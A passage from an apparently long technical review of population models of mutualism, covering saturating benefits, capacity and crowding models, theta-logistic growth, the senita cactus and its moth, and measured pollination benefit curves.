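|---|---|---|
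| 1 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.98 |

The exponential curve reaches 90% of its maximum at a partner density of 4.6, while the type II curve reaches it only at 18. The two species settle at a shared density of about 3.47 with exponential benefits, compared with 2.73 with type II benefits. Both equilibria are stable, and the upper limit is 4 in both cases. The choice of curve changes the equilibrium densities by about a quarter but doesn't affect whether the populations stay finite.

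Graves and colleagues wanted to replace Dean's *A simple model of mutualism* (1983), in which partners raise each other's carrying capacity towards a ceiling. Dean had found that two facultative partners reach a stable equilibrium from any starting densities, and that thresholds can appear when one partner is obligate. But Dean's equations break down as a carrying capacity passes through zero, the point at which a facultative species becomes obligate. Graves and colleagues avoided this by putting the ceiling on the growth rate instead. Their model can also have both a threshold and a stable equilibrium at the same parameter values, as Wright's does.

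Graves and colleagues use a lichen as their biological example, in which a *Peltigera* fungus lives with *Nostoc*, a bacterium that takes nitrogen from the air. The fungus is obligate, but the bacterium usually is not. When nitrogen is scarce, fewer than 10% of *Nostoc* cells specialise in fixing it if the bacterium lives alone, compared with more than 20% inside the lichen. In some species, over 90% of the fixed nitrogen ends up in the fungus. This is reasonable evidence that the fungus changes what the bacterium does and gains, but it reveals little about the shape of either benefit curve. Graves and colleagues only propose measuring that shape, by tracking each partner's growth rate against the other's.

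They also mapped which combinations of r0 for the two species allow coexistence. The region is large when one partner is facultative and tiny when both are obligate, so they suggest that pairs of obligate mutualists may be rare in nature. They acknowledge that the map uses only one set of values for the other parameters. More fundamentally, the size of a region predicts how common that type of pair is only if species are spread evenly across the map, and there is no reason to expect evolution to spread them that way.

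### What holds for any benefit curve

Several curves lead to much the same behaviour, which raises the question of how much the choice of curve matters. In *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*, Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025) leave the growth rates almost unspecified. They assume only that each species has a single unbroken nullcline apart from the axes, that the species grows on one side of it and declines on the other, and that the two nullclines cross without being tangent wherever they meet.

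Their main theorem is that every second equilibrium along a nullcline is a saddle. If each species also limits itself at all densities, as in Wright's model, the equilibria in between are all stable. The obligate pair of García-Algarra and colleagues fits this, with a saddle at 26 and a stable equilibrium at 59. An extension of the theorem covers equilibria where one species is missing. If a species has one stable equilibrium alone and another with its partner, and both are on the same nullcline, there must be a saddle between them. Thresholds of this kind are therefore not specific to the type II curve.

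A second result rules out endless cycles when both species limit themselves at all densities. The proof follows a small patch of starting points on a graph with logarithmic axes as each point moves according to the equations. In Wright's model, the area of the patch shrinks at a rate of s1N1 + s2N2. The benefits can move or stretch the patch without changing its area, because neither benefit depends on the recipient's own density. An endless cycle would form a closed loop on the graph. No point inside the loop could leave, so the area inside would have to stay the same. This contradicts the shrinkage, so no such cycle can exist.

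These conditions do not ensure that populations stay finite. The linear model with b = 1.5 meets all of them, yet its populations grow without limit. Mian and colleagues' examples include a linear mutualism whose nullclines never cross. In Wright's model, the ceiling and self-limitation together limit density. Two populations that are bounded and cannot cycle must settle at an equilibrium.

Mian and colleagues found cycles when they relaxed the assumptions. In one of their examples, species 2 helps species 1 when its own density is below 4 and harms it above that, and species 2 also benefits from the presence of its own kind up to a density of 16. The two populations then cycle indefinitely, passing through a phase in which each helps the other and a phase in which species 2 behaves more like a parasite. They know of no field study that reports sustained cycles driven by a mutualism, although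 long-term counts of both partners are scarce.

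## Carrying capacity and crowding as limits on the recipient

Handling time limits how fast a bee can use the flowers around it, even if it is the only bee there. Other limits depend on how crowded the recipients are. These are clearest in symbionts that live inside a host, such as the algae in corals, because the host is their habitat and more hosts mean more room.

### Partners that make room

The ecologist Robert Whittaker put this into a model in 1975, and May used the same form a year later. As Hale and Valdovinos set it out, each host adds room for α12 symbionts, so the symbionts can reach a density of

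C1 = K1 + α12N2

K is still the density without a partner, and C is the capacity with the partner's help. The symbionts grow logistically towards C:

dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − N1/C1)

If K1 is zero, the symbiont is obligate, since the environment supports no symbionts without hosts. The coefficient α12 is the one Gause and Witt used.

Wolin and Lawlor (1984) studied the case in which each species raises the other's carrying capacity in this way. The nullclines are then the same straight lines as in the Lotka–Volterra model. If both species have r = K = 1 and the same coefficient α, the lines cross at positive densities only if α is below 1.

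Maxin, Georgescu and colleagues (2017), in *Global stability of the coexistence equilibrium for a general class of models*, gave a test for runaway growth that covers this model and many others. When both populations are very large, with ρ individuals of population 2 for each individual of population 1, K1 is negligible and the capacity for population 1 is α12ρ times its present density. Population 1 therefore shrinks if α12ρ is below 1, and population 2 shrinks if α21/ρ is below 1. If some ratio ρ meets both conditions, neither population can grow without limit, because whichever one outgrows that ratio has too few partners to support it and shrinks. With α12 = 4, any ratio between 0.2 and 0.25 works if α21 = 0.2, but none works if α21 = 0.25. In general, a suitable ratio exists when α12α21 is below 1, which is also the Lotka–Volterra condition.

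Above that limit, both populations still grow without bound, but more slowly than in the Lotka–Volterra model. A partner that raises the carrying capacity can at most remove all crowding, and an uncrowded population grows at per-capita rate r, so growth is never faster than exponential. With α = 1.5, two populations that start at 0.1 reach 1.02 at time 3.04, when the Lotka–Volterra populations with b = 1.5 become infinite. The populations with α = 1.5 reach 20 at time 10 and 597 at time 20, doubling about every two time units. At α = 1, growth is eventually linear, with each population gaining about one unit of density per unit of time.

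Below the limit, the two models also differ in how fast the populations recover from a small loss. The recovery rate is 1 in the Lotka–Volterra model however close b is to its limit, but 1 − α in the capacity model. At α = 0.99 that rate is only 0.01, so half the loss remains after 69 time units. Slowing recovery therefore gives warning of the limit in the capacity model but not in the Lotka–Volterra model, although both predict the same populations.

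### Equal equilibria with different dynamics

A host population can offer only so much room if something else, such as light, also limits the symbionts. In *A simple model of mutualism*, Dean made the capacity level off for this kind of reason. To compare a limited capacity with Wright's limited benefit, let the capacity be

C1 = 1 + 3N2 / (2 + N2)

and likewise for population 2. The added part is the benefit curve from the last section. The equilibrium is again 1 + √3, or about 2.73, but the populations take longer to get there:

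| Time | Partner raises growth rate | Partner raises capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.70 |

In the capacity model, the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.27, which gives eigenvalues of about −0.73 and −1.27, compared with −2.0 and −3.5 in Wright's model. If a storm kills a tenth of both populations, 14% of the loss remains after one time unit in Wright's model and 48% in the capacity model.

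The reason is clear when the two equations are side by side. With C1 as above, Wright's is

dN1/dt = N1(C1 − N1)

and the capacity model is

dN1/dt = N1(C1 − N1) / C1

The growth rates in the two models are zero at the same densities, because dividing a growth rate by a positive number does not change its sign or where it is zero. The division only slows growth, by a factor of C1, which is 2.73 at equilibrium. An ecologist therefore cannot determine which model is right from counts of undisturbed populations.

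An experiment that adds a few recipients to partners at a density of 2.73 could distinguish Wright's model from the capacity model. In Wright's model, the recipients' per-capita growth rate would be 2.73, because each gets a full share of help. In the capacity model, it would be 1, the same as with no partners, because a rare population has no crowding for partners to relieve.

Wolin and Lawlor compared five models of this sort, which differed in whether the partner affected births or deaths and at what densities. According to Hale and Valdovinos, Wolin and Lawlor concluded that benefits that act when the recipient is rare are more stabilising, partly because populations return to equilibrium faster. The comparison depends on giving each model the same r. If r were 2.73 in the capacity model, the pair would return as fast as in Wright's, but each population would also grow faster without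 its partner.

Crowding can also reduce the benefit itself. Whittaker's hosts gained less from each symbiont as hosts became more numerous, and plants that share a limited number of bee visits are in the same position. A simple version is

dN1/dt = N1(1 − N1 + 3N2 / (2 + N1))

where the recipient's own density N1 is now at the bottom of the fraction. Two such populations also settle at 2.73. When their densities are equal, the equation is identical to Wright's, so the slower eigenvalue is again −2.0. With unequal densities the models part company. If something holds the partner at 100, the recipients settle at about 17 here, compared with 3.9 in Wright's model, because extra visits always help a population that has to share them. The pair stays finite anyway, since the help per recipient falls as recipients multiply.

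Dividing by a capacity causes trouble when the capacity can be negative. Suppose an obligate mutualist has K = −1 and r = 1, and its partner is absent. The capacity model then gives

dN/dt = N(1 − N/(−1)) = N(1 + N)

so a population that should die out instead grows faster than exponentially. This is the fault in Dean's model that Graves and colleagues set out to avoid. They point out that the graphs Dean published for obligate species are ecologically sensible but do not follow from his equations.

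A capacity can also rise more steeply than a straight line. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2014), in *New approach to modeling symbiosis in biological and social systems*, replaced 1 + αN2 with the exponential e^(αN2), partly to keep the capacity positive when the partner is a parasite and α is negative. For mutualists, this makes runaway growth more likely. At α = 0.2, equal populations settle at 1.30 if they start below 12.7 and grow without limit if they start above it. When α exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, they grow without limit from any start, whereas with the linear capacity they stay bounded for any α below 1. The paper also offers the model for social pairs, such as basic and applied science. The exponential comes from a mathematical method for extending the linear form to strong interactions. Nothing in biology obviously requires each additional partner to multiply the recipient's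 capacity, so the runaway growth probably reflects the choice of curve more than how symbiosis works.

### When a partner weakens crowding

Seeds that fall beneath their parent often die, because the enemies that attack the species gather where it is dense. An animal that carries seeds away removes some of these deaths. The obvious way to model this is to subtract the partner's help from the self-limitation coefficient:

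dN1/dt = N1(1 − (1 − cN2)N1)

where c is the amount that each unit of partner density takes off. This looks much like making room, but it is more dangerous. Once N2 exceeds 1/c, the inner bracket is negative, and each additional recipient speeds up the growth of all the others. LibreTexts calls growth of this kind "orthologistic".

Two equal populations stop growing where

1 − N + cN² = 0

With c = 0.2, there is a stable equilibrium at 1.38 and a saddle at 3.62. A pair that starts at 3.5 falls back to 1.38, and a pair that starts at 4 reaches infinity in finite time. Above c = 0.25 there is no equilibrium, so every pair grows without limit, even though the partners are facultative and have ordinary self-limitation. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a benefit strength of 0.25 would not cause unbounded growth in such partners.

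A ceiling on the help prevents this only if it is lower than the self-limitation coefficient. If partners can reduce that coefficient by up to 1.5, and it starts at 1, crowding still changes sign when partners are abundant.

Wolin and Lawlor's models include both a version that can run away and one that cannot. They treated crowding as two processes, a fall in births and a rise in deaths. In one model the partner reduces the effect on births without limit, which leads to the equation above. In another it can at most cancel that effect, and deaths keep rising with density. Suppose births and deaths each account for half of the crowding:

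dN1/dt = N1(1 − 0.5N1/(1 + N2) − 0.5N1)

Two equal populations settle at √2 (about 1.41), and neither can stay above 2 however many partners it has. The second version is much more believable for seed dispersal. At most, an animal can save every seed that crowding would have killed, which makes a crowded forest no better for seedlings than an empty one. Hale and Valdovinos add that the number of seeds able to germinate sets a further limit.

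### Crowding that gets steeper

All the models so far let crowding rise in a straight line when the partner is absent, as Verhulst did. When linear benefits lead to infinite populations, theorists have usually blamed the benefits. Moore, Catella and Abbott (2018), in *Population dynamics of mutualism and intraspecific density dependence*, kept the linear benefits and changed the crowding instead:

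dN1/dt = N1(r1 − s1N1^θ + b12N2)

This is the θ-logistic model with a mutualist added. At θ = 1 it is the Lotka–Volterra model. If θ is above 1, crowding accelerates, so its effect is slight at low density and increases more steeply as the population grows. If θ is below 1, crowding decelerates, so each added individual has less effect than the one before. Boucher and colleagues had already listed strong density dependence among the factors that can stabilise a mutualism, but few theorists had changed the shape of that dependence.

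Take r = s = 1, θ = 2 and b = 1.5. Equal populations stop growing where

1 − N² + 1.5N = 0

and the only positive solution is N = 2. An extra unit of density in both populations always adds 1.5 to the benefit. It adds about 2N to the crowding, which is less than 1.5 when the populations are small and 4 at equilibrium. The eigenvalues there are −5 and −11, so the pair returns quickly after a disturbance. A stronger benefit only moves the equilibrium outwards, to 15.1 at b = 15, because N² eventually exceeds any multiple of N.

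With θ = 0.5 and b = 0.2 the condition is

1 − √N + 0.2N = 0

In terms of √N, this is the same quadratic as in the seed-dispersal example, so √N is 1.38 or 3.62, and N is 1.91 or 13.1. The lower equilibrium is stable and the upper one is a saddle. Two equal populations grow without limit if they start above 13.1, or from any starting size if b is above 0.25.

| b | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
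| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 (runs away above 78.7) | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.91 (runs away above 13.1) | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | no equilibrium | 2 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | 2 |

Moore and colleagues searched numerically for equilibria at densities up to 10^100, with θ and b each ranging from 0.01 to 100. Whenever θ was above 1, they found exactly one equilibrium with both species present, and it was stable. Whenever θ was below 1, they found either no such equilibrium or two: a stable one and a saddle at higher densities.

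For very small θ, they report that any mutualism at all led to unbounded growth. This probably reflects the range of their search. With r = s = 1, equal partners have a stable equilibrium as long as b is below

θ(1 − θ)^((1 − θ)/θ)

This limit is 0.70 at θ = 0.9, 0.25 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0037 at θ = 0.01. The limit at θ = 0.01 is positive but smaller than the weakest benefit in their search. The limit at θ = 0.9 is more worrying for the linear model, because even slightly decelerating crowding lowers the limit by almost a third.

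They also found a trade-off between stability and benefit. Populations with decelerating crowding gain more from the same partner, as the row for b = 0.2 shows, but lose their equilibrium sooner. Both effects occur because, near a density of 1, each extra unit of density adds about θ to the crowding. When θ is small, a little help from a partner supports many more individuals, who then help the partner in turn. This feedback can make both populations grow without limit.

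Moore and colleagues add that populations with decelerating crowding are larger even without a partner, but this claim is less general. The density without a partner is (r/s)^(1/θ), which rises as θ falls if r is larger than s, but falls if r is smaller. Which is larger can depend on whether density is measured in single animals or in thousands. In the table, K is 1 throughout, and the benefit is still larger with decelerating crowding.

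### One accelerating partner, and crowding of mixed shape

May needed only one species' benefit to saturate for stability, and Hale and Valdovinos conclude from Moore and colleagues' work that accelerating crowding in one species is also enough. This is true if crowding in the other species is linear. With b = 1.5 for both, θ = 2 for population 1 and θ = 1 for population 2, the populations settle at about 3.07 and 5.60. If θ is instead 0.5 for population 2, they have no equilibrium and grow without limit, because population 2 rises roughly as the square of population 1, fast enough for its benefit to offset population 1's squared crowding. The product of the two values of θ must be above 1 for the populations to be stable at every benefit strength.

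*Facultative Mutualisms and θ-Logistic Growth* (2023) proves much of what Moore and colleagues had found by computer. If crowding accelerates in both species, facultative partners with linear benefits reach a single equilibrium from any starting densities above zero. If the benefits saturate, populations stay finite for any positive θ. For example, equal partners with θ = 0.5 and the benefit 1.5N/(1 + 0.5N) settle at about 13, compared with 2.73 when crowding is linear.

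The paper also treats births and deaths separately, with an exponent for each. Moore and colleagues had reported that one accelerating process was enough to make the equilibrium stable. The later paper gives a counterexample with exponents of 0.5 for births and 1.1 for deaths in both species. It has a stable equilibrium at densities of 0.13 and 2.99, but also an unstable one, a saddle, at 3.04 and 18.05.

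The paper suggests that there are never more than two such equilibria, but by its own theorem these populations must stay finite, so those that start above the saddle have to settle somewhere. Solving the equations at high density gives a third equilibrium, at about 74 million and 94 million. The exponent of 1.1 does eventually stop growth, but only at densities millions of times higher than those at the saddle. No real population would reach such densities, so for practical purposes this pair grows without limit.

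### Evidence on the shape of crowding

The protection that accelerating crowding gives real mutualists depends on how common it is. Moore and colleagues suggest that plants are good candidates, because a plant's risk of death may change little until its neighbours start to shade it, and then rise steeply. Moore and colleagues also cite African hoofed mammals, in which adult deaths increase with density while juvenile deaths stay fairly constant. An older theory predicts accelerating crowding in slow-breeding species and decelerating crowding in fast-breeding ones.

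The largest survey points the other way. Sibly, Barker and colleagues (2005), in *On the regulation of populations of mammals, birds, fish, and insects*, estimated the relation between population size and growth rate in 1,780 series of counts. In all four groups, growth rates fell quickly as populations began to increase and then flattened out, which corresponds to θ below 1. *Facultative Mutualisms and θ-Logistic Growth* puts the average share of decelerating cases at 78%, with the highest share in fish. (The literature is confusing here because Sibly and colleagues call this shape concave, while Maxin and colleagues call it convex.)

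If this result is right, most animals have the kind of crowding that makes a mutualism with linear benefits more fragile. But the survey did not include plants or separate mutualists from other species. A pollinator with linear crowding could still form a stable pair with a plant whose crowding accelerates.

The result is also disputed. ConservationBytes' *Fanciful mathematics and ecological fantasy* (2010) calls it perhaps the most controversial use of the θ-logistic model. *Comment on "On the regulation of populations of mammals, birds, fish, and insects"*, published in *Science*, objected that Sibly and colleagues had confused continuous-time models with discrete-time ones, and that their estimates seemed biased. It added that migration and interactions with predators or prey could produce the same pattern, and that the best-fitting models could not explain the oscillations in the data.

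Clark, Brook and colleagues (2010), in *The theta‐logistic is unreliable for modelling most census data*, rejected the method more broadly. One difficulty is easy to show with arithmetic. Written in terms of K, the growth rate of a population on its own is r(1 − (N/K)^θ). Close to K this is almost a straight line, whose slope depends only on r times θ. Three quite different populations can therefore look alike:

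| Density | r = 1, θ = 0.5 | r = 0.5, θ = 1 | r = 0.25, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1K | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.9K | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 1.1K | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.053 |
| 4K | −1.0 | −1.5 | −3.8 |

Between 0.9K and 1.1K, the growth rates differ by less than 0.004, a difference that ordinary variation in the weather would hide. Most populations that ecologists count for years stay fairly near K, so the counts contain little information about θ.

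The problem is worse for mutualism than for most uses of the model. Mutualists raise each other's populations above K, so whether they grow without limit depends on how steeply crowding reduces growth at those densities. Population counts can't easily separate the effect of crowding from the partner's benefit, since a population that stays above K does so with its partner's help. A direct test would be to stock a habitat well above K, remove the partner and measure how fast the population declines.

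## Measured benefits and costs in the senita cactus and its moth

Handling time, limited room and crowding restrict how much help a population can use. A partner can also do harm that increases with its numbers, and then the mutualism itself can limit growth. Ecologists have studied this effect in detail in the senita, a columnar cactus of the Sonoran Desert, and the small moth that pollinates its flowers and eats its fruit.

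A female senita moth collects pollen by rubbing its abdomen over a flower's anthers (Fleming, Holland and Molina-Freaner, 2020, *Pollination Biology of Sonoran Desert Succulents and Their Pollinators*). It then flies to another cactus, rubs the pollen onto a stigma and lays a single egg in that flower. The larva bores into the young fruit, eats the developing seeds and then tunnels into the stem to pupate, which makes the fruit drop off with any remaining seeds.

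The moth uses no other plant. The cactus can't fertilise itself, but bees also pollinate it, so it depends slightly less on the moth. Fleming and Holland (1998), in *The evolution of obligate pollination mutualisms*, attribute a quarter of the fruit set in 1995 to two species of bee, but at most a tenth in 1996, when the flowers usually closed before sunrise.

The cactus also drops many young fruit within about six days of flowering, because it lacks the water and nutrients to ripen them all. This fruit abortion kills any eggs and larvae inside the fruit, which may keep the moths from destroying the cactus.

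### Subtracting the cost from the benefit

Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002), in *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, proposed writing the effect of a partner as a gross benefit B minus a cost C, both of which depend on the partner's density N2:

dN1/dt = N1(B − C − d1 − s1N1)

Here d1 is the death rate, so population 1 declines without its partner. The Lotka–Volterra model for an obligate mutualist is the special case with B = b12N2, C = 0 and r1 = −d1.

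The shape of the net benefit, B − C, depends on both curves:

| Gross benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | Linear, but negative when partners are rare | |
| Linear | Linear, less steep | Linear | |
| Linear | Zero up to a threshold, then as steep as the benefit | Rises, then stays flat | |
| Saturating | Constant | Saturating, sometimes negative at first | Aphids that feed ants in return for protection |
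| Saturating | Saturating at a lower level | Saturating | Many plants and their pollinators |
| Saturating | Linear | Rises to a peak, then falls | Plants that house ants |
| Saturating | Saturating more slowly at the same level | Rises to a peak, then falls towards zero | Senita and yucca |

Holland and colleagues suspect that saturating net benefits are the most common in nature. They compared three forms of net benefit:

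linear: mN2 − c

saturating: uN2 / (1 + uN2)

peaked: uN2 / (1 + uN2) − vN2 / (1 + vN2), with u larger than v

Population 1 stops growing where N1 = (B − C − d1)/s1, so its nullcline has the same shape as its net benefit. If the net benefit rises and then falls as partners become more common, the nullcline does too, and population 1 dies out when its partners are too rare or too common.

### Moths per flower

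The senita's benefits and costs depend on the number of moths per flower. This ratio is x = M/(FP), where M is the number of moths, P is the number of cacti and F is the number of flowers each cactus opens per night.

If moths visit flowers at random, and the average flower receives ux effective pollinations, the chance that a flower receives none is e^(−ux). The same reasoning applies to surviving larvae, at a lower rate v because many eggs die. Each fruit can support only one larva. This gives

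share of flowers pollinated = 1 − e^(−ux)

share of flowers with a surviving larva = 1 − e^(−vx)

The paper uses u = 4 and v = 2. If moths lay eggs only in flowers that they pollinate, the difference between the two shares is the share that can ripen:

| Moths per flower | Pollinated | With a larva | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.35 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 98% | 86% | 12% |
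| 2 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

Pollination levels off first, and after that extra moths mostly add larvae. The full equations are

dP/dt = P((1 − a)cF(e^(−vx) − e^(−ux)) − d1 − s1P)

dM/dt = (1 − a)FP(1 − e^(−vx)) − d2M

where a is the share of flowers that set no fruit even with enough pollen, and c is the share of ripe fruit that leads to a new cactus. (The moth equation as printed also contains c. This must be a slip, because the moths would then die out at all the parameter values in the paper.) The moths have no self-limitation term, but they share a limited number of flowers, so each moth leaves fewer offspring as moths become more numerous.

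Holland and colleagues first used a version of the model in which pollination and egg-laying were independent, so some eggs were laid in unpollinated flowers and died. In that version, rare moths could die out when flowers were too plentiful, because few flowers received both pollen and an egg. The researchers considered this biologically unreasonable for an insect that pollinates the flowers in which it lays.

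### What the field counts show

In *Geographic and population variation in pollinating seed-consuming interactions* (1999), Holland and Fleming found that 37% of flowers across five populations set fruit and 22% produced mature fruit. Larvae ate 25% of the immature fruit. In *Mutualistic interactions between Upiga virescens (Pyralidae), a pollinating seed-consumer, and Lophocereus schottii* (1999), they found that 40% of flowers set fruit, larvae destroyed 21% of the developing fruit, and only 20% of eggs produced a larva that survived to eat fruit.

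They summarise this as a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4.8, which is 1 divided by 0.21, so it seems to compare all developing fruit with the fruit that larvae destroy. Fleming and colleagues describe it as the ratio of mature to destroyed fruit, but that ratio would be nearer 3.8.

More pollen doesn't produce more fruit in the senita cactus. *Testing hypotheses for excess flower production and low fruit-to-flower ratios* (Holland, Bronstein and DeAngelis, 2004) compared natural pollination with hand pollination, using 177 flowers on 11 cacti. Fruit set was 38.0% with natural pollination and 33.5% by hand, a difference well within the sampling error. The cacti therefore seem to abort fruit because they lack resources.

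The abortion also seems to be indiscriminate. The team put zero to four eggs in hand-pollinated flowers, one flower per treatment on each of nine cacti. Six of the nine flowers with no eggs set fruit, as did six of the nine with four eggs. Nine flowers per treatment is a small sample, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference.

Holland, Buchanan and Loubeau (2004), in *Oviposition choice and larval survival of an obligately pollinating granivorous moth*, counted the eggs in 596 flowers on 22 cacti. The last column of this table shows the most even spread possible with the same number of eggs:

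| Eggs in the flower | Observed | Random spread | Perfectly even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 63.4% | 54.4% |
| 1 | 39.4% | 28.9% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1% | 0% |

The moths clearly avoid laying on flowers that already have an egg, but not always. The paper measures evenness with the variance-to-mean ratio, which equals 1 for a random spread, and reports a value of 0.248. That value can't be right, because even a perfectly even spread would give 0.54 here. The observed percentages give about 0.71, roughly two-thirds of the way from random to perfectly even.

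These counts support the model's use of one larva per fruit, an egg-laying rate v below the pollination rate u, and F = 20, since the cacti opened 10 to 40 flowers a night. Holland and colleagues give no field estimates for u, v, c, the death rates or the self-limitation of the cacti, and they assumed the shapes of the model's two curves. Measuring those shapes would require following the cacti at very different moth densities. A later US National Science Foundation grant, listed on Grantome, proposed experiments on how each partner's density affects the other.

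### How abortion can create an equilibrium

With the model's values d1 = 0.1, d2 = 1, s1 = 0.001 and c = 0.13, a cactus that opens 20 flowers can replace itself only if more than 3.8% of them ripen. Whether enough ripen depends on abortion and on how the moths spread their eggs.

If eggs fall at random among the pollinated flowers and the cactus aborts nothing, moths increase until there are 0.80 per flower, when each moth just replaces itself. At that density, 96% of flowers have pollen and 80% have a larva, which leaves 16.2% to ripen. That is enough to support about 321 cacti.

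If 30% of flowers now fail to set fruit even when pollinated, the moths lose offspring and fall to 0.36 per flower. The share of flowers pollinated drops to 76%, and the share with a larva drops further, to 51%. Even after abortion, 17.5% of flowers produce ripe fruit, more than before, because far fewer larvae eat the fruit. The cactus population rises to about 355.

Random egg-laying protects the cactus because some flowers receive several eggs, of which at most one can produce a surviving larva, while other flowers receive pollen and no egg. If moths spread their eggs evenly, they waste fewer eggs and leave fewer flowers without one.

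Holland and colleagues represent even laying by splitting v into the number of eggs per moth and the chance that each survives. They give only the product, 2. With three eggs per moth and two-thirds of eggs surviving, the results are:

| Spread of eggs | Share that set no fruit (a) | Moths per flower | Pollinated | With a larva | Ripe fruit | Cacti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.80 | 96% | 80% | 16.2% | 321 |
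| Random | 0.3 | 0.36 | 76% | 51% | 17.5% | 355 |
| Even | 0 | 0.95 | 98% | 95% | 2.5% | none |
| Even | 0.45 | 0.39 | 79% | 70% | 4.7% | 21 |

In the third row, the moths increase until almost every fruit contains a larva. Only 2.5% of flowers ripen, less than the 3.8% that the cacti need to replace themselves, so the cacti die out and the moths follow. In the fourth row, abortion kills enough larvae to hold the moths at 0.39 per flower. As a result, 4.7% of flowers ripen, and the two species can coexist at a stable equilibrium.

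Too much fruit abortion also drives the moths extinct, which leaves the cacti without a pollinator. When moths are rare, each leaves on average at most 2(1 − a) offspring before it dies, where a is the fraction of fruit aborted. If a exceeds 0.5, that is fewer than one offspring per moth, too few to replace the moths that die.

This is a problem for the model, because about 60% of real senita flowers set no fruit. The likely error is the assumption that a fixed share of pollinated flowers always fails. A cactus short of water drops the fruit it can't ripen, but when moths are rare, few flowers are pollinated and there may be little fruit to drop. Suppose instead that each cactus can carry fruit from up to 40% of its flowers and aborts only the surplus. If moths lay their eggs at random, both species then persist, at about 293 cacti and 0.25 moths per flower.

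The chosen rates also overstate how much fruit the moth destroys. With u = 4 and v = 2, larvae destroy at least half of the pollinated fruit at every moth density, whereas the field studies found that they ate about a quarter or less.

The model shows how abortion could rescue a mutualism, but the field data leave open whether senita needs it to survive. If 20% of eggs produce fruit-eating larvae and 40% of flowers set fruit, then about half of the eggs in retained fruit survive. With four eggs per moth, v is still 2 at that survival rate, but even laying without abortion supports about 50 cacti.

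Fruit abortion could limit moth numbers without having evolved to do so. Holland and colleagues found that cacti with more flowers attracted more moths, so surplus flowers probably help a cactus spread its pollen, though they leave fewer resources for fruit. In *Evolutionary stability of mutualism*, a later model of the senita, cacti can maximise their own reproduction by making excess flowers and aborting fruit, which also keeps moth numbers below a destabilising threshold. Both explanations may be true, and separating them by experiment would be difficult.

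### Do measured benefits level off or decline?

Seed-eating pollinators are unusual, so the decline in net benefits at high density might not occur in more ordinary mutualisms. *Curvilinear costs and benefits in food-for-protection mutualisms* (Ness 2009) is a meta-analysis of published studies of ants that defend plants or insects in return for food. In most studies, ant density rose linearly with the food on offer, which suggests that each extra ant costs the partner about the same. Protection, however, often levelled off as ant density rose, especially in specialised plants that house ants.

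A saturating benefit and a linear cost produce a net benefit that peaks. If N ants bring a plant a benefit of 3N/(2 + N) and each costs it 0.3, the net benefit is highest at about 2.5 ants, and with more than 8 the plant is worse off than with none. But the meta-analysis treats the two curves separately, and many plants may never attract enough ants to pass the peak.

Morris, Vázquez and Chacoff (2010) measured the net benefit of pollination directly in *Benefit and cost curves for typical pollination mutualisms*. They put mesh bags over flower buds, opened the bags for different lengths of time once the flowers were out, and counted the insect visits to each flower. They fitted ten curves and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, a score that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

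| Plant | Flowers | Plants | Measure of success | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit | 190 | 8 | Pollen grains on the stigma | Saturation and a slight peak tie |
| Atamisque, a desert shrub | 157 | 5 | Share of flowers that set fruit | Peak at 8 visits, zero after 10 |
| Bluebells | 670 | 9 | Seeds per flower | Saturation |

The grapefruit data can't distinguish between the two shapes because few flowers received many visits. The fitted curve peaks at 7.8 visits and declines only slightly beyond that. If honeybees remove pollen after the peak, the flower may still have enough left for a full set of seeds.

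The atamisque result is stronger. The best peaked curve scored 7.4 points better than simple saturation, and Morris and colleagues treat a difference of up to 2 points as a near tie. But the team pooled flowers from only five shrubs and could not assign visits to flowers at random. If the most-visited flowers happened to be on a poor shrub, the decline would look steeper than it is.

A saturating net benefit can include a hidden cost, as it does in bluebells. Some bumblebees bite through the base of the flower and take nectar without touching the stigma. Bitten flowers generally made fewer seeds than unbitten flowers with the same number of ordinary visits, though the difference shrank as those visits increased.

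In Morris and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments on typical pollinators, the benefit to the plant most often levelled off as visits increased. The next most common result was a straight rise over the range tested. For one beetle-pollinated plant, the benefit peaked and then fell in one of two years. Both studies of figs, whose wasps breed inside the fruit, also found a peak. This fits the idea that seed-eating pollinators are more likely to become harmful when common, but there are few studies. A straight rise might also level off, and a plateau might turn down, at visit rates nobody tested.

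Fitting a curve to the net effect of visits can't separate their benefit from their cost. Morris and colleagues suggest fully pollinating flowers by hand and then exposing them to different numbers of visits. These visits couldn't add any benefit, so any fall in seed production would be a cost.

Saturation and a peak both cap the plant's gain, so the difference between them matters little for runaway growth. It matters when pollinators are very abundant, because extra visits then have no effect under saturation but reduce the plant's reproduction beyond a peak.

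The net benefit to a whole plant could level off as visits increase, even if the net benefit to each flower peaks and then declines. If an atamisque flower fails after ten visits, for example, the shrub may put the water and sugar it saves into other fruit.

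## Nutrient limits in microbes that feed each other

The models so far limit mutualists by assuming a shape for a benefit, a cost or the effect of crowding. For microbes in a laboratory vessel, a modeller can instead represent the limits by tracking everything the microbes grow on. The usual experiment pairs two auxotrophs, strains that cannot make some nutrient they need. Each releases the nutrient that the other lacks, and both also live on a sugar that neither can make.

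### Keeping count of the sugar

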